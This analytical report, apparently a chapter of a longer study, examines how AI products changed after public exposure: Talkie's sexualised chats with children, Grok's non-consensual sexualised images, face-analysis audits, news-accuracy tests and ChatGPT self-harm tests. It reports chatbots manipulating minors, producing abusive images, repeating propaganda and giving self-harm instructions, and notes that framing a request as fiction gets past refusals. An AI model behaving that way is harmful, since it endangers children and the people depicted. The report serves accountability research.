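By June 2026 the Herald Sun, an Australian newspaper, had published accounts of Talkie from families and teachers. One mother said that a character had encouraged her 13-year-old daughter to "shower" with it and suggested that she upload pictures of herself. The app offered characters such as Santa and Elsa, and suggested replies that steered users towards flirtation, so a child didn't have to think of anything sexual to type. Talkie stayed in the App Store for months afterwards.

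Australia's ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism then investigated Talkie together. Parents in Australia and the United States told reporters they had found sexually inappropriate and abusive conversations between their children and the app's characters. The reporters also obtained company documents. *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one document stated the aim to "continuously deepen emotional bonds", and that engineers had instructions to mark a chatbot down in testing if it couldn't keep a conversation going.

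Apple removed Talkie worldwide, citing sexual content, after the reporters approached it for comment, according to Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026). The exact date is uncertain. Faisal cites a tracking service that recorded Talkie's disappearance from all 51 national App Stores it tracks on 17 and 18 November, a week before the investigation came out on Wednesday 25 November. AppleInsider's *AI chatbot companion app Talkie pulled from Apple App Store after investigation* (2026) dates the removal to that Wednesday. The earlier date seems more likely, since the Bureau had already checked on Tuesday whether the app was still on Google Play.

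If so, Apple acted before publication, much as Meta had when it deleted its rules. It responded quickly to the reporters' request for comment, though nobody has said what day they sent it, and slowly to earlier public reports. Alternatively, Apple may have been removing companion apps in general, since several others had left the App Store since mid-October, and the reporters' questions led it to remove Talkie sooner.

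Apple's removal of Talkie stopped new iPhone downloads, but people who already had the app could keep using it, according to Faisal. Anyone could still reach it through the web, and it remained on Google Play, where users had downloaded it more than 50 million times. OpenAI's suspension of a toy maker had cut off the model behind teddy bears that children already owned, whereas Apple's removal still let children who were attached to a Talkie character keep talking to it.

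App stores also have only crude information about age. Both stores rated Talkie 18+, but the app's own stated minimum was 14 or 16, depending on the country, and users reported their own ages. Faisal reports that an eSafety survey found that around 50,000 Australian children aged 10 to 17 had used Talkie. eSafety also describes search filters for "not safe for work" characters, which suggests that the app's designers knew about its sexual content.

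MiniMax did not respond to the ABC and did not immediately respond to Reuters, so its only known defence is the app's age rating and sign-up limits. Two of its partners, Together AI and AI/ML API, had publicly claimed that MiniMax trained its models on Talkie conversations. When the ABC asked, they denied it and removed the claims, so published text was the fastest thing to change, as it was at Meta. MiniMax had told the design company Canva that its H3 video models were not trained on Talkie conversations, but that assurance covers only those models.

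China, MiniMax's home market, shows what a law can add to public exposure. In July 2026 it banned intimate AI relationships for minors and ordered companion apps, including Xingye, to develop guardrails against emotional dependency. ByteDance and Alibaba also disabled humanlike characters and customised agents in their apps. Reuters hasn't measured how well these changes work, but they reached several companies within months, without a reporter having to expose problems at each one. Talkie operated outside those rules and stayed in Apple's store until November.

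The Chinese measures also provoked a widespread backlash from users who had grown attached to their characters. Losing a companion can cause real distress, whatever the reason for the loss. A primary school teacher told the Herald Sun about a boy in grade five who arrived at school distraught because his mother had deleted Talkie from his iPad, and with it "his girlfriend". His reaction is a reason to remove companions gradually and with some help, but it is a stronger reason not to give them to ten-year-olds.

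## Grok: sexualised images of real people and a sequence of partial restrictions

Apple privately threatened to remove Grok ten months before it removed Talkie. Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI develops and his social network X offers. People were using it to turn ordinary photos of women and children into sexualised images. In January 2026 X and xAI restricted this use in steps, first for users who didn't pay, then for certain edits and certain countries. Reporters could still get such images after each step, and in June Canada's privacy commissioner considered the problem unresolved.

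xAI had dealt with an earlier scandal faster. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, and within days xAI edited the chatbot's system prompt and apologised. The images, by contrast, came from a feature that xAI had only just made easier to use, and it was attracting enormous traffic.

### The edit button

According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), people can use Grok privately inside X, through its own app and website, or by tagging the @Grok account in a public conversation. xAI regarded the account as just another way to use features it already offered. But the account posts its pictures in the conversation, where strangers and the person in the photo can see them.

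The @Grok account began making images in March 2025 and editing them about a month later. That July, xAI introduced a new model, Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving a person's face in an edited picture. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted.

Within days, users were asking Grok on a mass scale to undress people. xAI and X Corp., which runs X, told the commissioner that "adversarial users" had deliberately bypassed the safeguards. Some had, but *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that simple requests to remove a woman's clothes also worked.

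On 31 December Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported for The New York Times that Grok posted 311,762 images on X in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. Requests for such images had started before Musk's post, so it can't explain all of the increase, though it showed millions of followers what the tool could do. By 7 January some users were making images of women in swastika bikinis, and Futurism noted that one was a Holocaust survivor.

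### Replies from a chatbot and from a spokesperson

X Corp. says it started its crisis protocol on 28 December, shortly after it learned of the complaints. X Corp. and xAI said almost nothing publicly for several days. News stories quoted an apology from Grok for a sexualised image of two girls whose ages it estimated at 12 to 16. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that a user had asked the chatbot to write that apology, and that xAI had not commented. A chatbot will apologise for almost anything on request, so the apology was not evidence that anyone at xAI had decided to act.

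Fatimah (2026) reports in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that a second message, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them", also came from the Grok account. This makes it hard to know whether a person wrote it.

X first took a clear position when a spokesperson, quoted by TechSpot, said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". X would remove such material, permanently suspend accounts and work with the police. People who request illegal pictures should answer for them, but xAI's software made the pictures and an account run by xAI published them.

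*Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) reported that by 6 January the companies faced a backlash from governments around the world. That day X's head of product, Nikita Bier, posted that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. He didn't mention the images, and other news may have contributed, but the timing suggests that the scandal increased traffic.

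### Counting the images

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share of the full 4.6 million is about 3 million images. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to more than 23,000.

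Because the sample is so large, the sampling error in the estimate of 3 million is only about 30,000 in either direction. The estimate for children is less certain because it is based on 101 images, and sampling error alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000.

For interpreting CCDH's estimate, its definition of a sexualised image matters more than its sampling. CCDH counted any image that showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothes such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid intended to look sexual, so Musk's joke picture of himself would presumably count. CCDH did not say how many images were made without the consent of the person shown, as SpaceDaily noted, so the total can't be read as 3 million victims. Vergnolle (2026) overstates the findings in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* by writing that Grok generated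 at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That number is a central estimate rather than a minimum, and some of the images may not meet the legal definition.

Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over an earlier study of X. A court dismissed the suit, and he has appealed. Two other groups made their own counts and also found very large numbers of sexualised images.

| Who counted | Images examined | Result |
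|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire, 2% people who looked 18 or younger |
| The New York Times | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children |

The newspaper used one AI model to identify images of women and another to classify images as sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The share it found corresponds to 1.8 million images in nine days. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women.

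CCDH's sample starts on 29 December, one day after X Corp. and xAI say they began to investigate. On that timeline, Grok made all of the estimated 3 million images after the companies knew there was a problem.

### The restrictions of 8 and 14 January

On 8 January, 11 days after the companies say they began investigating, X limited the @Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers. Kapoor reports that the restriction was meant to stop anonymous abuse. Futurism objected that subscribers could continue as before and that the web version still made graphic images for free.

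xAI later told the Canadian commissioner that it did more that day, and also stopped the @Grok account from answering requests for sexualised images of identifiable people. There is some support for this. When AI Forensics looked again on 13 and 14 January, the share of Grok's images with people in minimal attire had fallen from over half to nearly 10%. A paywall would be expected to reduce the number of images, but not the share of them that were sexualised, unless paying users made much tamer requests. A filter was probably working on the public account before X announced one.

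On 14 January, X announced that nobody, including subscribers, could still use the Grok account to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. X also blocked all users from generating new images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothes, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", which it didn't list. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* also reports that X blocked editing worldwide but generation only in some places.

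Officials were acting at the same time:

| Date in 2026 | Nearest official act | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, asks X for an explanation by 9 January | None |
| 8 January | Italy's privacy regulator issues a warning | Images from the @Grok account for subscribers only |
| 10 and 11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia, block Grok | None |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | None |
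| 14 January | California's attorney general announces an investigation | Block on editing real people, and country blocks |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation | None announced |

The first restriction came before any country had blocked Grok and before Ofcom opened its investigation, so neither could have triggered it, though X may have anticipated them. Ofcom had already given X until 9 January to explain itself, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026). A restriction on 8 January would have given X a measure to cite in its response.

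Too much happened in the six days before the second restriction to tell from the dates which event mattered most. California announced its investigation only hours before the restriction, which left very little time to design and install a filter, so the earlier blocks and Ofcom's investigation are more plausible causes.

The wording of the second restriction is better evidence of X's motives than its date. The restriction applied only in countries where the images were illegal, which suggests that X was worried about legal liability, at least for that part of the change. If X had been responding only to disgusted users, it would have had no reason to allow the images elsewhere.

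The public timeline also left out Apple's role. According to the Office of Senator Wyden, three US senators had urged Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, writing that "turning a blind eye" would make a mockery of the companies' moderation. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes Apple's 30 January reply to the senators, which NBC News later obtained. Apple had found that both apps broke its rules and had rejected a first update because it "didn't go far enough". It then accepted a revised version of X but rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app. Apple approved a later version of Grok.

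The Next Web says this explains why xAI announced a series of seemingly inconsistent changes. It may well explain some of them, but the article doesn't date Apple's rejections, so they can't be matched to 8 or 14 January. Apple was itself under pressure from the senators, which makes it even harder to separate commercial from political causes.

Ofcom (2026) welcomed the measures of 14 January but kept its investigation open. The Commission said it would assess the changes carefully. Its case concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Changes made in January can't settle whether X had assessed those risks beforehand.

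### Tests after the restrictions

Grok's public account on X improved most. Conger and colleagues found that it largely ignored requests to show people in bikinis after mid-January, although it still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's app and website continued to make sexual images in private. PBS also reported that the new limits had not stopped the stand-alone version from making them.

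In *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, Desmarais (2026) reported a think tank's mid-January analysis in which an overwhelming majority of the users' content showed nudity or sexual activity. AI Forensics measured a much lower share, 10%, at about the same time, presumably because the two sets of images came from different parts of Grok.

Reuters ran the most careful test, reported in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters in Britain and the United States gave Grok photos of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked for sexual or humiliating versions, telling it that the people in the photos had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had also warned that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the image was meant to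 degrade the person.

On 27 and 28 January Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests, or 67%, down from 82% in the earlier test. With so few requests, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The companies didn't say whether they had changed anything between the two tests. Near-identical requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama produced no images, so the industry was well able to recognise such requests.

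xAI answered Reuters' questions with the words "Legacy Media Lies". It later told the Canadian commissioner that on 14 January it had extended the block on sexualised deepfakes to Grok inside X and to the stand-alone app and website. If it did, the block failed most of the time in both rounds. Reuters asked for neither full nudity nor explicit sex acts, so its results don't show how Grok would have handled those.

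By 30 January, Apple had concluded that Grok's app was substantially better, though Reuters had obtained its second batch of images only two days earlier. Apple may have tested a newer version, or it may have considered fewer failures sufficient.

A reporter for The Verge later tested Grok with photos of himself and found that it readily undressed men. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that it did this for free in the app, on the website and in the chatbot inside X. The tests show that people could still do this without paying after X had limited Grok's public account to subscribers. One man's tests can't establish that xAI protected women better, and Reuters had obtained pictures of both sexes.

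In April NBC News found dozens of sexual AI images and videos connected with Grok, according to NCOSE (2026), an American group that campaigns against sexual exploitation. xAI told NBC that it "strictly prohibits" users from making non-consensual explicit deepfakes and from using its tools to undress real people.

In June, WIRED reported that Grok's platform was still hosting highly sexualised AI images of famous women. xAI removed the pages WIRED had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Like Google's removal of two liver-test answers, this fixed individual examples. An old image that is still online doesn't prove that Grok would make the same image today, so WIRED's finding is better evidence about xAI's moderation than about its filters.

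### The Canadian findings

Canada's privacy commissioner opened his investigation on 15 January, the day after the second restriction, and published his final findings on 11 June. He found that the companies did not have valid consent to use people's photos in this way, and that a reasonable person would not consider that use appropriate.

The companies argued that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate, and that users' purposes were personal and artistic. On this view, the user is the one using somebody else's photo. The commissioner replied that X Corp. and xAI built and hosted the tool, collected the photos and offered the service as a business. The companies had also conceded that they had no process for checking whether the people in the pictures agreed. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes a similar change of approach in Europe, where data protection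 authorities in Ireland and Britain opened their own investigations. Under privacy law, a company may be at fault for processing the photo at all, however quickly it deletes the result.

The report also describes xAI's privacy assessment, in which the company had foreseen that people might use Grok to make images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. To address this, xAI relied on its existing safeguards and a limit on how many requests people could make without logging in. It rated the occasional sexualised deepfake as a "low" risk and did not consider that large numbers of people might make them at once. X Corp. did not update its assessment for Grok Imagine until March 2026, eight months after the model's release. In the new version, it wrote that the December incident "evidences the effectiveness" of its response protocol.

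The commissioner disagreed because the companies had taken more than ten days to introduce technical limits. He also questioned their evidence of progress. X Corp. told him in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but did not give the number before or after. Half of CCDH's daily average would still be about 136,000 images a day, though the true number was surely much lower by then because X had restricted the feature to subscribers. xAI gave no measure of progress for its app and website.

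By 6 March, X had removed 126 posts containing child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images after complaints from users in Canada. User reports were not enough, because a person has to know an image exists before reporting it, and many of the people pictured probably never found out.

In his preliminary findings, the commissioner had recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine on all their products until they could show that the safeguards worked. They refused, saying they were already taking all reasonable steps, but they described further measures. These included better detection of minors and of requests to alter clothing, and an end to free image generation in the Imagine section of the stand-alone product. They also agreed to a yearly independent audit and quarterly reports with statistics.

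The commissioner called this encouraging but would not treat the complaint as resolved, because nobody had shown that the safeguards worked. He could do little about the refusal, and IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* reports that he used the announcement to ask for stronger enforcement powers.

### A court claim, Ofcom's update and a European ban

Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is asking a court to order measures that the Canadian commissioner could only recommend. After she publicly criticised Musk and Grok, users made sexualised images of her and a video that she says showed her being prepared for a sexual assault. In June she sued xAI in the High Court in London for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. According to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026), she asked in July for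 an order requiring "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from producing manipulated images of her.

An order of that kind would protect only Asato, since xAI could comply by adjusting its filters to recognise her name and face. Her lawyers also argue more broadly that the way xAI built and trained Grok made the images possible. If the court accepted that argument, it would matter to many more people.

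Ofcom gave an update on 14 October, nine months after opening its investigation. It had found that some people who hadn't verified their age could still see pornography on X, and X had since changed its systems to block this, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported. Ofcom would now concentrate on illegal content and on how X handles complaints. It had begun deciding whether X met its legal duties. Ofcom explains that if it concludes X did not, it must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond before making a final one.

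Six days later, in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, named X as an early example of changed behaviour. X had changed its age checks and met agreed targets for reviewing reports of hate and terrorist content faster. Neither improvement shows how often Grok still makes sexualised images of people without their consent.

The European Union's ban on AI nudification tools took effect at the start of December 2026. X had promised in January to block images of real people in revealing clothing wherever such images are illegal, so the ban could extend that promise across the EU. How far it extends depends on whether regulators apply the ban to general chatbots that people misuse, as well as to apps made for undressing people.

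Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or should have enforced the ones it had. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already required X to assess the risks of its service every year. None of X's three reports mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission could have challenged those omissions before December 2025. It had still not decided its case against X when the new ban began.

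## Products tested again after their failures were published

X claimed to have roughly halved Grok's forbidden images but gave no supporting figures, whereas Reuters could compare two rounds of its own tests. A company that announces an improvement chooses what to measure, which version to test and whether to publish the result, but it doesn't control any of these when outsiders repeat the test that exposed the failure.

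A second test shows a change only if the testers keep the questions, the scoring and the product's settings the same. Even then, a better score may have nothing to do with the exposure, because chatbots improve anyway when companies replace their models. Tests are also more likely to make news when the results are unusually bad, and a repeat of such a test will often score better by chance alone.

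A comparison group helps with both problems. Suppose a newspaper reports that one chatbot gets 40% of questions wrong but doesn't mention a rival that does just as badly. A year later, the first chatbot gets 30% wrong and the rival 31%. The publicity can explain only about one point of the first chatbot's ten-point improvement, because the rival improved by nine points without it.

### Face-analysis software from 2017 to 2019

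Gender Shades, the model for this kind of study, tested older, non-generative software that guesses from a photo whether a person is a man or a woman. In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three such products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, on photos of members of parliament. The products made the most errors on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the paper to the companies that December, and The New York Times covered it in February 2018.

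In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same photos through the three products again in August 2018. They also tested products from two companies that Gender Shades had not named.

| Company | Named in Gender Shades | Error for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
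| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The researchers did not share their set of photos with any company between the two tests, so the companies couldn't have trained their software on it. All three had released new versions by the second test, IBM after 66 days and the others after about six months.

IBM also published its own error rate for darker-skinned women, 3.46% on its copy of the test. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM counted only guesses its software made with more than 99% confidence, while the researchers counted every guess. IBM's figure was true, but it made the problem look nearly solved.

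There are good reasons to credit the exposure with much of the improvement. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates, and all three products improved most for the group the study had highlighted. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence, because nobody had tested their products in 2017. They did worse than the named companies in 2018 but may have improved just as much, as Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge. Kairos had also responded publicly to Gender Shades, so the publicity had reached it too. Buolamwini worked on both studies and had an interest in showing that the first had been effective.

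A follow-up study suggested that the improvement was narrow. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) used photos of 80 celebrities to test products from Microsoft and Amazon, which had both already been publicly audited, and from Clarifai, which had not. For each product, it measured the gap in accuracy between the groups the product handled best and worst. In guessing gender, the gap was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, but 19.1 for Clarifai. In guessing age, which the earlier audits had not covered, the gap was about 29 points for both Microsoft and Amazon.

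Raji and colleagues concluded that public audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test. The results fit this conclusion, but there are no earlier figures for age to show whether those gaps had been even wider. Age may also be harder to guess than gender, since all three products did worse at it. Four of the six researchers worked at Google, which competes with Microsoft and Amazon, and they did not test Google's products.

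### AI answers about the news

In December 2024 the BBC put questions about the news to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search service. It published the results in February 2025. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, joined the BBC for a second round, reported in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In that round, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested the same four assistants in late May and early June 2025.

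Journalists scored the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They judged accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it added opinions of its own. The possible ratings were no issues, some issues or significant issues. A significant accuracy issue, for example, was one that could materially mislead a reader.

Across all the broadcasters, 45% of 2,709 answers had at least one significant issue. That figure isn't comparable with the first round's 51%, because only the BBC took part in that round. The EBU compared the BBC's answers alone, 362 from the first round and 237 from the second.

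| Answers with a significant issue | December 2024 | May and June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Of any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Missing context | 22% | 13% |
| Confusing opinion with fact | 12% | 3% |

The overall drop is probably too large to be chance, but with samples of this size the drop in inaccurate answers could be.

The questions and the products both changed between rounds. The BBC used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round, then switched to the free versions that most people use. This probably made the second round's answers worse and hid some of the improvement. But the broadcasters also had to agree on their questions further in advance, so they asked less about fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. That would have made the second round easier, and there is no way to tell which change had the larger effect.

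The share of Gemini's answers with a significant accuracy issue fell from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve. Gemini had the most room to improve, and Google had released a new model between the tests. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in both tests, although OpenAI had updated that model repeatedly under the same name.

Gemini also began providing links more often, but its sourcing didn't get much better. In the first round, 25 of the BBC's answers, mostly Gemini's, had no direct link to a source, compared with one in the second. Yet 47% of Gemini's answers still had a significant sourcing issue, about the same as before. The new links often didn't support the answer.

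The broadcasters have an interest in the results because they want more control over how AI companies use their articles, and some publishers blame AI answers for losing them readers. Their journalists also judged how assistants treated their own organisations' work. Hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism among the four, but it couldn't remove a general suspicion of AI. The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no 2026 round seems to have appeared.

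### False claims and the end of refusals

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests the leading chatbots on false claims circulating at the time. It asks ten chatbots about ten claims in three ways each, which produces 300 answers. One prompt is neutral, one assumes the claim is true, and one tries to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025).

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compared chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025. Over that year, the chatbots stopped refusing to answer. The July 2025 figures below come from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

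| Round | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Corrected the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Whether the chatbots got better or worse over the year depends on the value of a refusal. For every 100 questions, they gave 31 fewer refusals, 17 more false answers and 14 more correct ones. NewsGuard's broader failure rate, which counts refusals as failures, fell from 49% to 35%. The newer chatbots may be more useful to someone who wants to know whether a rumour is true, but a refusal was safer for anyone who would have believed the false answer.

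Even among the questions chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%. The chatbots had presumably refused many of the harder questions. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), AI companies had made their chatbots decline fewer prompts and let them search the web. Both changes made the products more useful but also exposed them to propaganda websites. Public criticism of false answers evidently did not stop companies from making them more common.

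The yearly comparison is weak evidence, however, because NewsGuard uses new claims each time and the companies had updated their models. The false-answer rate rose by 15 points between July and August 2025 alone, nearly as much as over the whole year. NewsGuard suggested that July's results were better because there had been less breaking news. A round may have 300 answers, but they concern only ten stories, so a few unusually confusing stories can change the average.

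Reusing the old claims would create a different problem, because the questions would become easier even if the chatbots stayed the same. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that journalists debunk a false story in the weeks after it appears, and chatbots then find the corrections. Corrections don't always help, however. In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found chatbots giving misinformation about claims both before and after it had published its checks.

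For a year NewsGuard published only averages, arguing that the whole industry had the problem and that naming companies would draw too much attention to the worst one. Gender Shades had relied on the opposite idea, that companies act when the public can compare them with their rivals. NewsGuard changed its mind in September 2025 and published each chatbot's score. The Decoder reported that Claude had repeated false claims in 10% of its answers and Gemini in about 17%, while Perplexity had gone from a perfect score to repeating them almost half the time. Each chatbot gave only 30 answers, so Claude's 10% is three answers. Gemini was among the best here but the worst of the four assistants the BBC tested, so a good score on one news test is weak evidence of a good score on another.

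NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found a false-answer rate of just over 28% in January, after NewsGuard had named the companies. The rate was lower than in the previous August but higher than in the previous July. Any effect of naming the companies was too small to distinguish from the usual variation.

For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. In mid-July 2026, the chatbots corrected the false stories about three-quarters of the time. That is about ten points higher than in August 2025, but the difference isn't evidence of improvement because the new test covered fewer chatbots and left out the prompts designed to defeat safeguards.

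Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the answers marked as failures still gave useful context and links. DuckDuckGo, whose search engine also produces AI summaries, made a similar complaint. The objection about scoring has some merit, because NPR counted mixed answers as failures. One of these, from Meta AI, treated a false story as a real magazine report and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that the chatbot had found no official confirmation. The objection about rarity is weaker, because propagandists deliberately target subjects on which there is little reliable information, and a test of resistance to propaganda has to include them.

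Other critics say that NewsGuard's leading and malicious prompts provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard answers that people do ask such questions, some to confirm what they already believe and others to produce propaganda. That justifies including the prompts, but an average that gives each type of prompt equal weight doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user will see a false answer. NewsGuard also sells data that AI companies can use to train their models and build safeguards, so bad results help advertise its product.

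The companies' reaction to NPR also shows how a re-test can mislead. NPR gave Microsoft the questions on which its Bing search engine had failed, and those searches no longer produce an AI summary. Google said it had updated some of its answers too. Repeating the 30 questions now would show an improvement even if both search engines handled every other false story as before. Using new questions makes the comparison less exact, since small differences in wording can matter. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a June 2026 study of six chatbots that found "acute fragility under imperfect prompts".

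### ChatGPT and self-harm

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, the group that counted Grok's images, has tested ChatGPT twice. The first report, *Fake Friend* (2025), found that ChatGPT would give instructions for self-harm and write goodbye letters for children contemplating suicide. More than half of the answers to 1,200 prompts were harmful, according to The Jed Foundation's *When AI Hurts the Youth It Claims to Help*.

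For its second report, *The Illusion of AI Safety*, CCDH sent 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to both GPT-4o and its replacement, GPT-5 (Quinn, *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*). GPT-5 gave 63 harmful answers and GPT-4o gave 52, according to a Guardian article carried by the patient-safety site pslhub. When asked for the most common methods of self-harm, GPT-5 listed six, while GPT-4o told the user to get help.

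Using the same prompts for both models makes this a cleaner comparison than the BBC's or NewsGuard's. But the difference was only 11 answers in 120, and if the two sets of answers were independent samples, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. The result is better evidence that GPT-5 had not improved on these requests than that it had become worse. It also can't show how OpenAI responded to the first report, because GPT-5 came out at almost the same time.

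CCDH tested different abilities from the psychiatrists and the MIT lab, who found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o, so the results may not conflict. The psychiatrists looked at how well the model recognised and responded to someone who was unwell, while many of CCDH's prompts asked directly for dangerous material. A model could become better at responding to unwell people and also more willing to provide dangerous material. CCDH also counted a fictional suicide note as harmful. A novelist might reasonably ask for one, but a teenager might also ask, having learned that calling a request fiction gets around a refusal.

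CCDH campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies, so alarming results support its case. OpenAI has the opposite interest, and its own figures are much more favourable. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August 2025 and 3 October versions of GPT-5 on the same tests, where higher scores are better.

| Subject of the test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
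| Mental health (new test) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Self-harm instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Self-harm intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Sexual exploitation | 0.785 | 0.910 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.720 | 0.800 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |

By far the biggest gains are on two tests that OpenAI created after releasing the August version and then ran on that old model. The gains may be real, and they concern the problems that had brought the company lawsuits and bad press. But OpenAI both wrote the tests and trained the newer model, probably with the same idea of a good answer in mind, so a high score was likely.

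The older tests allow a rough comparison between subjects within the same product. Scores for self-harm rose by 6 to 9 points. Scores for sexual exploitation and non-violent wrongdoing, which had drawn less public criticism of ChatGPT, rose by 13 and 8 points. Self-harm scores improved no faster than the others on these measures, so general improvement in the model could explain the change even if the publicity had no effect.

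Outside testers have found a pattern like the one in *Saving Face*. In November 2025, Common Sense Media saw progress on explicit talk of suicide, the subject of the best-known lawsuits. But ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI remained unsafe for teenagers with other conditions, including anxiety, eating disorders and mania. About a fifth of young people have a diagnosed mental health condition, and most of them will never have the kind of conversation that companies have worked hardest to detect.

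Complaints made privately may achieve very little. CCDH researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful answers through the form OpenAI provides for users in the European Union. OpenAI did not respond to 19 of the 20 reports, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. By contrast, Google and Microsoft changed individual answers after NPR contacted them.

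### How much of the improvement to credit to exposure

The clearest improvements in generative products were fewer missing links, fewer opinions presented as facts and better responses to explicit talk of suicide. Chatbots did not become reliably better at rejecting false news stories, and Gemini's links still often did not support its answers. GPT-5 was no more likely than its predecessor to refuse the dangerous requests in CCDH's tests.

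Public exposure probably contributed to the better responses about suicide, because companies concentrated on the subject that had got them into trouble. The evidence that it improved the news results is weak. All four assistants the BBC tested received the same bad publicity, so there was no unexposed product to compare them with, and the assistant whose accuracy improved most had a new model. Google's AI Overviews also became more accurate when Google changed models. Gender Shades provides stronger evidence of the effect of exposure than any of the generative AI tests, because companies named the study in their own announcements and the errors it had publicised fell sharply.

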